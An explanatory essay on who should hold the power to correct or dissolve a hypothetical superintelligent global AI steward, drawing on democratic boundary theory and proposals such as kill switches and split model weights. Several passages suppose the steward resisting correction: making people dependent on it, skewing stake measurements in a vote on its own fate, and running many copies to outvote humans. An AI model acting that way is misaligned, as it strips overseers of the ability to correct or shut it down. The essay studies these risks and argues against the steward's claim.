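# Who should have a say in correcting a global AI steward: the all-affected and all-subjected principles

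## The steward, the keys and the question of who may use them

A global AI steward is a hypothetical superintelligent AI system, with cognitive abilities far beyond any human's, that governs some or all of the world's affairs on humanity's behalf. If people keep the power to change such a system or end its rule, they must also decide who has a right to share in that power. Democratic theorists have long asked how to settle who takes part in a decision before anybody votes. Their two best-known answers are to include everyone affected by the decision or everyone subject to the power.

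### What a steward would do

No global AI steward exists, so any description of one has to come from proposals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early and unusually concrete proposal in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a great many robots. It would work to abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its task. Its programmed goals would include two limits on its rule. It would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years (a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary), and it would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand.

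In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) specifies a more constrained superintelligent authority with a fixed mandate, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve it, and would have to reauthorise it at intervals.

A steward might also come about without anyone having planned one. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would follow if a project built AGI, an AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It argues that if progress from there to superintelligence were fast and concentrated enough, the project could become a de facto world government. The project's governing board would by default have the final say over the document that sets the AI's goals. Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule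 this out, but that is reason enough to ask who would sit on such a board and on whose behalf.

Suppose a steward inspects dangerous laboratories in every country and divides the water of rivers that cross borders. Correction means changing its goals, mandate or conduct, or suspending it. People might rewrite the rule it uses to weigh farms against cities, remove rivers from its mandate, reverse a single ruling, or switch it off for a month while engineers look for a fault. Dissolution means ending its role permanently, which requires more than switching it off. Somebody has to take over the inspections and the division of water immediately, and after a few decades of stewardship, few officials may still know how to do this work.

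### What it means to hold a key

A key is a share, legal, technical or both, in the effective power to correct or dissolve the steward. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes several in its plan for an AGI project with nine founding states: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would spread its data centres over the founders' territory, with half of them in the United States, and give every founder's leadership access to kill switches. It would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and give each founder a part, so that unlocking the whole would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Changes to the fundamentals of the "model spec", the document that sets out the AI's aims, would need both two thirds of a weighted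 vote and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the weighted vote.

On the plainest reading of the plan, one government could stop the machines within its reach, but changing what the AI is for would take at least six governments, including the United States, because the others together hold only 48 per cent. So who should have a key may depend on what the key does. A person could think that many parties should be able to halt a steward and few should be able to rewrite it, or the reverse.

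Governments outside such a scheme are states without keys, with no share in the power over the steward even though it may govern or affect their citizens. Forethought would invite other countries to buy in, and its draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI.

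Goertzel's AI Nanny has no keys in this sense. Its goals take account of the majority of humankind only by having the system predict what most people would oppose if they knew about it. People could offer suggestions, and the system would have a mandate to consider them with an open mind, but Goertzel admits that it might misread that mandate along with its other goals. Standing, as the term is used below, concerns the power to stop or change the system, which is more than having it take one's views into account.

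All this assumes that the keys work, meaning that the steward is aligned well enough to accept correction even when it could resist. This is a large assumption. Rost makes it too, and notes that researchers have yet to show that a system capable of resisting correction can be made to accept it. One present-day attempt at something similar, on a much smaller scale, is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026. Anthropic's first aim for the models is that they be "broadly safe", which it explains as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI during the current phase of development. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes an 84-page document that is written primarily for Claude itself and tries to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. Even if this method worked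 perfectly on a steward, someone would still have to decide which human mechanisms are appropriate.

### Power, authority and standing

Who can correct the steward is a question of power, and depends on who controls the data centres, passwords and armies. Who may lawfully correct it is a question of authority, and depends on the treaty or charter that set the steward up. Who ought to be included is a question of standing, meaning a rightful claim to take part in deciding whether to correct or dissolve the steward. Power and authority don't settle who has standing, because people who ought to be included may have been given neither.

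Someone can easily have power over the steward without authority, or authority without power. Forethought proposes its kill switches and divided weights because the United States, with half the data centres on its soil, might seize full control once AGI existed. It would then have power without authority. A delegate whose vote the operators ignored would have authority but no power, and so no key. A farmer in a country that never signed the treaty, whose river the steward has diverted, has neither. The principles of democratic theory are supposed to determine whether she has standing.

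The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft assigns authority without addressing who is entitled to a say. It is framed between the United States and China, with other nations to join later, and the members of an Executive Council would have the authority to modify it. There are practical reasons for starting with two states that lead the field by a wide margin, but those reasons concern power and leave open whether anyone else was entitled to be consulted.

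### Governing AI and being governed by it

MIRI's draft would restrict AI, while a steward would be an AI that rules. Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*, name this difference, which the phrase "AI governance" tends to blur. Governance of AI consists of the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use the technology; their main example is the European Union's AI Act. Governance by AI happens when institutions build AI systems into their own governing, as a public authority does when it uses an algorithm to detect suspected fraud. A steward would be close to the most extreme form of governance by AI. The keys belong to the governance of AI, because they are how humans would still govern the steward.

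Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, think authorised and mandated bodies need different justifications. Citizens authorise some bodies directly, as when they elect a parliament, and those bodies set a society's aims and make coercive decisions. Authorised bodies then delegate narrower tasks to mandated ones, such as a benefits agency. An unbroken chain from the people to the decisions makes the arrangement legitimate. They argue that an AI system might become a mandated body. It could not be an authorised one, however good its decisions, because democracy is also an ideal of self-determination, in which the people who must comply with rules have had the chance to authorise them as equals.

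Erman and Furendal reject the objection that voters could authorise an AI just as they authorise a member of parliament. They reply that this assumes an agenda is already in place, and that people have to set the agenda together. If they are right, a steward can be legitimate only as a delegate, and the keys keep it one. Even as a delegate, it fits their scheme badly, because they confine mandated bodies to administrative, non-coercive work, and a steward that can shut a laboratory against its government's wishes has coercive power.

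Their account also doesn't settle which people a chain of legitimacy should reach, and without an answer no one can say whether the chain is unbroken. This gap becomes serious at a global scale. They consider the EU's rules legitimate because the chain runs back to EU citizens. Yet they also mention the hoped-for "Brussels effect", by which European law sets the standard elsewhere. People in Lagos or Lima may then live with rules whose chain of legitimacy ends in an electorate they do not belong to.

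### The dam and the next valley

Suppose a town of five thousand people votes to dam its river, and the reservoir will flood farms in the next valley, where three hundred people live under a different council. The vote follows the town's rules and the dam wins comfortably, but while every adult in the town can vote, nobody in the valley can.

Theorists call the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the demos. The question of who belongs to the demos for which decisions is called the boundary problem. The town cannot settle whether to let the valley in by voting, since it would first have to decide who could vote on that, so it needs a principle. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to a power, for example by being bound by its rules or coerced by it, should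 have a say in how it is used.

The farmers clearly get a say under the all-affected principle, but their case is arguable under the all-subjected principle. The town's bylaws don't bind them, though they could argue that a council coerces them by flooding their land just as it would by sending bailiffs to take it. The two principles are so similar that writers switch between them. Erman and Furendal refer in one place to participation by those whom decisions affect and in another to decisions by the people whom rules bind. Within a single state this does little harm, because most of the people affected are also bound, but at the dam the choice of principle determines whether three hundred people can vote.

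The political philosopher David Miller thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on who gets a vote. In a paper that Bowman reprinted in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), he divides the problem into constituency (who decides), domain (where and to whom the decision applies) and scope (which matters the body may decide). He illustrates scope with Oxford City Council, which can make decisions about rubbish collection but not about health services. In the ideal case the three fit together, so that a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for an area that they and only they inhabit.

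In the dam example they do not match, because the constituency stops at the edge of town and the effects of its decision extend beyond it. Miller's account allows more than one way to fix this. The valley could get votes, which changes the constituency. The town could lose the right to build anything that floods land outside its limits, which shrinks the domain. Or dams could move from the town's agenda to that of an authority for the whole river, which changes the scope. Miller warns against choosing the first remedy by habit, because including a group helps it only if its presence changes what happens. Three hundred new votes from the valley may change nothing against the town's five thousand.

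### When the domain is the whole world

The stock cases in this literature, such as Miller's nuclear power station near a border, resemble the dam case: people on one side of a border make a decision, and people on the other side object. Robert Goodin, in the same volume, explains why drawing electorates by geography once made rough moral sense. People who live near one another deal with one another more often, more deeply and more predictably than with distant strangers, so a geographic electorate included most of the people its decisions affected. Goodin argues that globalisation has made geography an unreliable proxy. A steward with a worldwide mandate would make it useless, because a herder in Mongolia and a banker in Zurich would live under the same decision-maker even though they may never noticeably affect each other.

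If the steward's domain is the whole world, it includes every living person, and the dispute over who falls inside it loses most of its point. This also affects some of Miller's repairs. Nobody can widen the domain, because no one lives outside it. Narrowing it would mean releasing some country from the steward's rule, which is already a partial dissolution and would itself need somebody's decision. Narrowing the scope is still possible, and would leave people less to fight over because the steward would do less.

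The remaining argument is about people who are all within the steward's domain. If the steward diverts a river that matters a great deal to forty million of them and hardly at all to the rest, it is unclear whether everyone should have the same say in reversing the decision, or whether people far away should have any. Governments may claim to speak for their people, even for those who did not choose them. Some will hold that being within the domain entitles a person only to fair treatment.

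Even a global steward would not entirely remove the question of where the demos ends. A steward with a limited mandate might leave some countries unbound while its decisions still changed their weather or their trade, and the two principles would then give different answers, as they do in the dam example. Bowman also points out that theorists must say which kinds of being can belong to a demos, including whether future people, animals or AI systems can, and geography doesn't settle that.

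There are four competing views of who should have standing to correct the steward. On the all-affected view, everyone whose interests the steward affects should share in the power to correct or dissolve it. On the all-subjected view, that power belongs to everyone the steward governs. On the state-based view, peoples decide through their governments, which hold the keys and cast the votes. On the outcome-based view, the keys should go to whoever will use them best, even if that leaves most people without one.

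## The all-affected view: everyone whose interests the steward touches

### Interests, and why borders stood in for them

In *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to their 2024 volume *Empowering Affected Interests*, Fung and Gray borrow a case from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate or escape the rising sea, and others get worse storms. Texas officials don't mind the project, and the federal government doesn't notice it. Fung and Gray then suppose that Americans did notice, found that they would gain, and backed him. Under the all-affected principle, their support would not be enough, because the project affects everyone in the world and so everyone should have a say in it. A steward would be in the billionaire's position permanently, because its decisions would help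 some people and harm others on every continent.

One reason to give a say to people with something to lose is to protect them, since those who decide without them have little reason to take their losses into account. Another is self-rule. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, base the principle on personal autonomy. They argue that people should direct their own lives and, where a decision can only be collective, should at least share in making it. A farmer whose river the steward has diverted will have to live differently, so on this view she has a claim to a say whether or not her government ever signed an agreement.

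Anyone who wants electorates to stop at borders has to explain why a border cuts such claims off. The best explanation Goodin can find is that people who live near each other have traditionally had close dealings. His test case is Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, idealised as a country that neither affected the outside world nor was affected by it (in the version of his chapter in Fung and Gray 2024, part 1, *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*). In that Japan, living nearby, having interests at stake and being under the same laws all pick out the same people, so nobody has to choose between these criteria. Elsewhere they can pick out different people, as when a woman barely knows the family next door but has constant, deep dealings with her grown children abroad. If close dealings are the reason to share an electorate with neighbours, they are an equally good reason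 to share one with distant people we deal with closely.

Goodin suspects that much of the resistance to this conclusion protects privilege. Middle-class Britons who gained the vote in the nineteenth century were reluctant to extend it, since every new voter diluted their own power. Governments that held keys would have the same motive to find outsiders' claims unconvincing.

### From "actually affected" to "possibly affected"

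Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, asked what "affected" must mean if the principle is to identify an electorate before anybody votes. His answer widens in stages. To illustrate them, suppose a motion would take a river out of the steward's mandate.

The obvious reading, which gives a vote to everyone the decision actually affects, is circular because whom it affects depends on how the vote goes. Suppose a motion would change the water supply of forty million people downstream. They are affected only if it passes, so if it fails, this reading implies that they had no claim to vote. Officials would need the result before they could draw up the electoral roll, but the result depends on who is on the roll.

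One way to escape the circle is to give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome of the motion would affect, whether or not that outcome comes about. The people downstream then have votes either way. But this electorate is still too narrow, because it depends on how the motion is worded. A ballot that offers two ways of sharing the river between two provinces leaves out a third province that would have gained from an option nobody listed. Whoever words the ballot can therefore shut people out by never raising what concerns them. To prevent this, the electorate has to include everyone with a stake in any option that could have been on the agenda, which means everyone who might be affected by any decision the body has the power to make. For a national government that can set tariffs and start wars, this is virtually everyone in the world.

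Giving a say only to the people whom a decision will probably affect leaves a weaker form of the circularity, because how probable an outcome is depends partly on who votes. A probability cut-off would also exclude people who face a small chance of ruin, and they may want a say more than most.

The first steps of this argument are more secure than the last. The circularity does seem to rule out the "actually affected" reading. The point about agendas shows that the people who set them shouldn't also control the electorate, but it doesn't show that a remote possibility of being affected gives as good a claim as a near-certainty. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's expansive reading as the only coherent one, but argues that it defeats the principle's purpose. Theorists wanted the principle to draw boundaries between electorates, and it can't do that if it puts everyone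 in every electorate.

### Dahl's Latin American friend

The American political scientist Robert Dahl anticipated this problem in 1970. As Fung and Gray recount, he thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed some awkward consequences. Three residents of one city might have different stakes in its schools and its zoning, so perhaps each should vote on only some matters. People who paid more tax might claim more voice. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because American politics affected them so profoundly. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd, though Goodin, who quotes the passage in Bowman's volume, thinks it clearly troubled him.

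The friend's suggestion is awkward largely because the United States is one country among many. Its elections settle thousands of matters that hardly affect him, and a vote would give him power over those too. If the principle gives him a vote, it also gives one to billions of others, and Americans become a small minority in elections that decide most of their own public life. The same reasoning would give everyone a vote in every other country too.

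There is only one worldwide steward to vote about, and it has no home population for foreigners to outvote. The chance that it will affect any given person is also substantial. A system that can redirect rivers and close laboratories could change a herder's grazing one year and her medicines the next. Even the weakest part of Goodin's argument is more plausible here, because a superintelligence with a broad mandate could do so many things that nobody can be sure of being unaffected. A nearly universal electorate, which seems absurd for a national parliament, therefore seems to match the population that such a steward rules.

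A universal electorate would still be awkward for local matters. If a town wanted the steward to repair one faulty sluice gate, eight billion people would get a vote on the repair. Goodin would handle this as federations do, by leaving local matters to small electorates and keeping a higher tier, with limited powers, for matters that cross borders. David Held's tests for deciding which level should act, quoted in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, could help assign matters to the right tier. The tests are which peoples a problem significantly affects, how severely it affects them, and whether dealing with it requires action at a higher level. But many corrections would matter enormously to tens of millions of people and slightly to everyone else, which makes them neither local nor planetary.

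### Weighting votes by what people stand to lose

Suppose someone proposes a correction that would stop the steward from maintaining the flood defences of several large river deltas. The 100 million people who live behind those defences could lose their homes and livelihoods, which we can count as a stake of 10 each. The other 7.9 billion people would each save a little money, a stake of 0.1. If everyone has one vote and votes for their own interests, the correction passes by 79 to 1.

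Goodin has argued that giving votes to people with nothing at stake may do no harm, because they will stay at home or vote at random, and random votes cancel out. But the outsiders in this example each have a tiny stake, which gives them all a reason to vote the same way, so their votes add up.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* observes that if people's right to take part rests on their interests, it is by no means obvious that everyone's right should be equal. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that it should not be equal when people's stakes differ. They say, in passages that Angell and Huseby quote with approval, that the usual argument from equal respect to equal power assumes that people have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are unequal, they argue, equal power is disrespectful to those with most to lose, because "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes".

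Angell and Huseby's own rule is that a person's share of the vote on a decision should equal her share of everything at stake in it. If person *i* has stake *s*ᵢ, her voting weight is *s*ᵢ divided by the sum of everyone's stakes. In the delta case:

- the residents' stakes add up to 100 million × 10 = 1,000 million;
- the outsiders' stakes add up to 7.9 billion × 0.1 = 790 million;
- the residents therefore hold 1,000 ÷ 1,790, or about 56 per cent of the vote.

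The correction fails, although 79 times as many people wanted it as opposed it. Angell and Huseby show the appeal of such results with three voters and three proposals. Each voter strongly favors one proposal and mildly dislikes the other two. Equal votes defeat all three proposals by two to one, while weighted votes pass all three, so each voter gets what matters most to them.

Theorists who accept weighting disagree about what to weigh. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure a stake by the standards of social justice, so people who have less than justice entitles them to would get more votes. If the delta residents are poor, they would get still more votes. Angell and Huseby object that someone would have to choose the correct theory of justice before the vote, though people disagree about that question and should settle it together. They add that poor people might use the extra weight to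 vote for unjust policies.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. With 100 points each per year, a delta resident might put 50 on the flood defences and an outsider half a point, which restores the ratio of 100 to 1. But a resident who also has a large stake in the steward's rulings on fisheries and malaria will soon run out of points. Angell and Huseby think this is a mistake, because she should be able to influence her own life, and having a large stake in one decision doesn't reduce her stake in another.

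They also think it wrong to count a person's influence elsewhere against her. Their example is a Frenchman and a Swede who both fall in love with Australians and so care about Australian border rules. Since France is more powerful than Sweden, the Frenchman already has more power over the world, and equalising power would give his vote in Australia less weight than the Swede's. They call this fetishism about resources, and in the Australian case it is hard to disagree. I think it is much easier to disagree in the case of a steward, or at least a defender of Goodin and Tanasoca could say so, because a citizen of a government that holds a key already influences the steward through that government. Counting this against her in a world vote would mean counting influence over the same decisions.

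One worry about weighting votes by the strength of people's interests is that rich people, who own things in many places, would get votes in all of them. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake is a poor guide to the strength of an interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A village about to lose its way of life can therefore outweigh a billionaire about to lose an investment. This is plausible, but it means that somebody has to judge how strong each interest is, because the weights can't be calculated from financial stakes alone.

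### Who would measure the stakes

The delta result depends on two numbers that nobody would know precisely: the outsiders' average stake and the residents' stake. If the outsiders' average stake is 0.13 instead of 0.1, their total rises to 1,027 million and the residents lose. The residents also lose if their own stake is 7.5 instead of 10.

Asking people how much they have at stake won't work because, as Goodin points out, they would exaggerate to get more votes. Angell and Huseby grant that an official body might find the data very difficult to gather and might intrude on people's privacy in doing so. Once a steward exists, it would be the obvious candidate to gather the data, because it would have the river models and the health records and might be the only one able to estimate what would happen if the defences failed. But the vote is about whether to correct the steward, so it would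 have a stake in the result. Even without lying, it could change that result through a few defensible choices about how to compare a lost home with a higher food bill, and people who relied on it for their measurements would be badly placed to notice.

A biased steward could also do damage under equal votes by misleading voters, but voters can choose not to believe it. Under weighted votes, its bias would directly change how much each vote counts. This is a good reason to prefer cruder weights that people can check for themselves. A treaty could fix a few bands in advance, such as everyone living below a certain flood line, everyone else in the river basin, and the rest of the world. The bands would be unfair to many individuals, and people would still have to agree on how much each band should count, but they could do so before they knew which correction was coming. If everyone got equal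 points to spend, no one would have to measure their stakes, although voters could still bluff about where they meant to spend their points.

Goodin himself would avoid weighting votes where he can. He thinks one person, one vote is fair when the elected body handles so many matters that people's stakes roughly even out. This doesn't work for a school board or a water board, whose business always matters more to some people than to others. By this reasoning, equal votes would be fair for electing representatives who could correct the steward across a broad mandate, since a delta resident with a great deal at stake in floods may have little at stake in Arctic shipping. A referendum on one correction is much more like a water board. Dissolving the steward is harder to place because it would affect every part of the mandate at once, but a delta that would flood without the steward has more to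 fear from it than a mountain town.

### Nozick's suitors

All of this assumes that an effect on someone's interests gives that person at least some claim to a say. Robert Nozick denies this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her decision will deeply affect all four, but nobody would suggest that the five should vote on whom she marries. Weighting votes by how strongly people are affected makes the problem worse, because the most desperate suitor would get the heaviest vote among the four.

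Goodin could reply that the all-affected principle tells us who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. Which matters those are is a separate question, and a principle of limited government leaves some decisions, surely including whom to marry, to the people making them. The example of the suitors would then show only that the all-affected principle doesn't apply to every decision.

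A country that houses a steward's machines is the most likely to claim that correcting the steward is its own private business. Forethought's plan would put half the data centres in the United States. If an American government wanted to switch them off, it could argue that the buildings and the electricity belonged to it, and that other countries, like rejected suitors, were affected by its decision but had no right to a say in it. This argument would have some force if the steward were merely a service that one country lent to others. It has much less once the steward governs. Rejected suitors can go on running their own lives, but countries that have handed over their flood defences and laboratory inspections can't easily take them back. Owning the data centres also doesn't give a country the right to decide how other people are ruled from them.

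This reply somewhat weakens the all-affected view. It distinguishes the steward from the marriage because the steward exercises public power over people, which is much closer to the test used by the all-subjected principle. The size of the effects can't distinguish the two cases, since a broken heart may be worse than a small change in the water supply. So affected interests may settle who votes about public power, but the view needs another principle to identify which powers are public.

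### Gould's complaint about equality

In a chapter of *Taming Economic Power* (Fung and Gray 2024), the philosopher Carol Gould objects that the all-affected principle "lacks a notion of equality". She starts instead from common activity, arguing that people in a community or firm with shared goals have equal rights to decide its direction because they are equal members of it. Effects are almost never equal, so an electorate based on them gives people different rights from one decision to the next. It also has to be re-formed each time, and somebody must keep deciding who is in it, which lets existing power relationships persist.

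Gould grants that the principle would treat people equally if it included the whole world, as Goodin's version does, and that this might suit truly global concerns such as climate change, even though each person's contribution among billions would be minuscule. A worldwide steward seems to fit this exception. But a defender of the all-affected view can use the exception only by giving everyone the same vote, and equal votes would leave the deltas to flood. If she weights the votes again to protect the deltas, Gould's objection applies again.

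The best defence of weights is that equality does not require equal votes. On Fung and Gray's account, proportional influence respects each person as a free equal, which is different from treating everyone identically. The same rule applies to all, so a banker in Zurich would get the heavier vote if the steward proposed to drain Lake Zurich. This seems right for a single decision, but it is less convincing over decades if the same people always have the most at stake. Those who depend most on the steward would have the heaviest votes on whether to dissolve it, so a steward could make itself harder to remove by making more people dependent on it. People it had badly harmed would also have heavy votes, but the two groups would not necessarily balance.

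Gould's test may be more useful than her complaint. She would give people a right of democratic input when a decision seriously affects their ability to fulfil their basic human rights, and full rights of participation in some cases where they will be more affected than the decision-makers. The delta residents easily pass this test, while people who stand to save a little money don't. The test also uses a single threshold instead of a fine scale, which makes it harder to manipulate, although someone must still set the threshold. If it were the only rule for who votes, the residents would decide alone, and the 7.9 billion people who pay for the defences would have no say. Gould instead adds it to an electorate of equal members, to protect people outside that electorate. A charter for a steward could borrow the idea by giving everyone an equal vote and requiring separate consent from any group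 whose basic rights a correction would put at risk.

### Animals, future people and other AIs

The phrase "everyone whose interests a decision affects" is not limited to living humans. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, in Bowman's volume, use the case of AI to work out what the limits should be. They argue that a being affected by a decision belongs in the demos only if it is also a political patient, with interests that deserve political concern, and a political agent, able to act or judge politically.

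The first condition is necessary because, in a thin sense, anything organised around a goal has interests, including a virus or a present-day AI system. A principle that counted such interests would give viruses a vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore count only psychological interests. They find it more plausible to require consciousness, the capacity to experience such things as pleasure and pain, than autonomy, the ability to form and pursue a plan of life. Requiring autonomy would put the interests of small children beyond political concern altogether. Under the consciousness requirement, many animals count as patients. People voting on whether to divert a river ought to consider the interests of the cattle and otters along it, but these animals can't judge a motion, so they don't meet the second condition.

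Future people will presumably be both patients and agents, but they don't exist yet. Gustaf Arrhenius, in the same volume, suggests that "guardian angels" could vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. This is surprising, because a principle about who gets to choose would then also determine what they should choose. Future people might also outnumber the living many times over, so whoever appointed their guardians would control the result.

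AI systems other than the steward could one day satisfy both conditions, since neither mentions biology, though Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think it uncertain whether any will. If some did, and a correction would rewrite or delete them, the all-affected view would provide no principled reason to exclude them. But including them would create a serious practical problem, because a company or government could run a million copies of a qualifying system and claim a vote for each.

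### The steward's own claim

Dissolving the steward would affect the steward itself, if it has interests that count. Whether it does is an open question, since a superintelligent system might be conscious or might have goals but no experiences. Voters must also be able to judge a motion, which rules out otters, but the steward could do this better than any human voter.

Giving the steward one vote among eight billion would hardly matter. But suppose votes are weighted by stake, each person has a stake of 1, and 55 per cent of people want to dissolve the steward. That is 4.4 billion against 3.6 billion, so the steward would need a stake of more than 800 million to save itself. It could have that much weight if its interests really were that large, or if it measured them itself. If votes were equal, it could still outvote the majority by running enough copies of itself, provided each copy counted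 as a voter.

The all-affected view could deny the steward a say by reusing the reply to Nozick. An official facing dismissal has a lot at stake and may deserve a hearing and decent terms, but she gets no special vote on her dismissal, because the office was never hers. If Erman and Furendal are right that an AI can govern only as a delegate, the steward is in the same position. However, the official still votes as a citizen, and a steward whose interests count might claim an ordinary vote too.

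The AI system's own stake may also be smaller than it first appears. People could end its role as steward without destroying it, by storing it or giving it other work. If it has an interest in continuing to exist, that is a reason to choose one of these options. It would still lose the power to govern, but an interest in governing others is a poor basis for a vote on whether to keep governing them.

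## The all-subjected view: everyone the steward governs

### Being ruled

Suppose the steward orders a farmer to stop pumping from her river in August, and her crop fails. Another farmer, in a country outside the steward's mandate, loses just as much money because the steward's irrigation schemes have pushed down the price of wheat. The all-affected principle treats the two alike because their interests have suffered equally. On the all-subjected view, the first farmer has a complaint that the second doesn't, because the steward has told her what she may do on her own land and expects her to obey.

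Goodin and Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman's volume, connect this view with Rousseau and Kant, who thought that autonomous agents must give laws to themselves. Nobody can do that alone in a population of millions, but a person can belong to the group that makes the laws she lives under. If she doesn't, others rule her and she doesn't rule them in return. That makes her their inferior even if they treat her well, whereas merely being affected by something, such as a fall in the price of wheat, doesn't make her anyone's inferior.

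This argument holds up better than the all-affected one if the steward is both superintelligent and kind. If people need votes mainly to protect their interests, they would have little reason to want them under a steward that looked after those interests better than they could. But the steward would still be giving people orders they had no part in authorising.

### From a platitude to a vote

Defenders of both principles appeal to an ideal of self-rule. Vuko Andrić, also in Bowman's volume, tries to show that this ideal really supports only the all-subjected principle. He starts from a platitude that he takes to be true by definition, that democracy is the self-government of a people. The corresponding ideal is that a group should be entitled to govern itself. If A is the group that decides and B is the group it governs, the argument runs roughly as follows:

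1. A should be entitled to govern B if and only if A and B have exactly the same members.
2. In a democracy a group governs by making democratic decisions, so the same condition applies to A's right to make democratic decisions over B.
3. Democratic decision-making gives each member of the group an equal right to take part, so A should be entitled to decide if and only if it consists of all and only the people who should be entitled to take part.
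4. Therefore a person should be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if she belongs to B, the group over which A makes it.

The last step needs more support than the others give it. Suppose the citizens of Forethought's nine founding states govern the whole world through a steward. The first two steps imply that they have no right to, because the group that decides is far smaller than the group it governs. But they could correct the mismatch either by giving everyone else a vote or by governing only themselves. Andrić's formal version obscures this because its first line applies to every person at once and a later line drops the "every". He could repair it by adding that the right to take part in governing a group doesn't depend on who governs it now. For a steward, the gap matters in practice because it suggests that people without a say have a claim either to get one or to be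 left alone.

The same steps would lead to the all-affected principle if they started from the ideal that a group should determine its own affairs, and if affecting people's interests counted as determining their affairs. To choose between the two ideals, Andrić compares four decisions a country might make. It could subsidise timber when its neighbours badly need it to subsidise metal, demolish a church they hold sacred to make room for housing, go to war with them, or build factories whose smoke will blow over their cities. Most people would say that only the first two are the country's own business, and the all-affected principle seems to explain the other two better. Andrić replies by imagining that the neighbours get votes but lose because they are outnumbered. The war and the pollution would still be wrong, so he concludes that excluding the neighbours can't have been what made those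 decisions wrong.

Andrić's test proves less than he needs. If a majority voted to seize a minority's land, the seizure would be wrong even if the minority had voted too, but nobody would infer that the minority had no claim to a vote. An act can wrong people both by harming them and by excluding them from the decision, and the test shows only that the harm would be wrong even without the exclusion.

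Critics have also attacked the ideal of self-government. One vote among eight billion gives nobody control over a steward, so it is hard to see how a vote makes a person self-governing. Andrić accepts this and says that the group, not the individual, is self-governing. Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen object that a group would still be self-governing if it left out one member, so the ideal can't explain why that member should have a vote. Andrić suggests that self-government may come in degrees, like the number of correct answers in an exam, so that every omission lowers it. On this account it would be very low under Forethought's plan, since the nine founders have only about a tenth of the world's people. Andrić also grants that equality, and not only self-government, makes democracy valuable. This seems wise, because it is easier to say what a person loses by having a lower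 status than others than what she loses when a collective of billions is slightly less self-governing.

### Bound, coerced or dominated

Andrić leaves open what it takes to be subject to a decision. The most common answer is that the law binds you, and Ludvig Beckman, in his chapter in Bowman's volume, asks what counts as law. Force isn't enough to make a demand a law. A robber who demands a wallet coerces his victim, but a law is a rule that also covers future cases. Force isn't necessary either, since members of parliament are legally required to follow the legislative procedure, though they typically face no prosecution if they fail.

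Beckman concludes that law is an institutionalised system of norms, with rules of conduct, rules for making and changing them, and somebody with the authority to settle what they require. It doesn't need police. Courts and parliaments fit this description, as do companies, housing associations and well-organised pirates. Table manners don't, because nobody enacts them. But if dinner guests agreed on a procedure for choosing their table manners and on someone to interpret them, they would have made law in Beckman's sense, and anyone bound by it could ask for a say.

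So a steward wouldn't have to be a state to make law. If it issued general rules about rivers under a charter, and a tribunal had final authority to interpret them, everyone under those rules would have a presumptive claim to take part. But a steward could also rule by individual commands, telling one farmer to stop pumping and another to leave, without any general rules. Beckman doesn't count such commands as law, so these farmers would have no claim. A theory of who may correct the steward shouldn't exclude them, because arbitrary rule makes correction more urgent.

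A second answer is that people are subject to a power if it coerces them. States usually claim that they may close their borders as they see fit. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argued that we can't settle whether they may until we know to whom a state must justify its border controls. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so on his view the state must justify them to both. In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*, he argues that a state's border controls are democratically legitimate only if both citizens and foreigners can take part in the processes that produce its border laws. This reasoning leads him to a demos with no fixed boundary.

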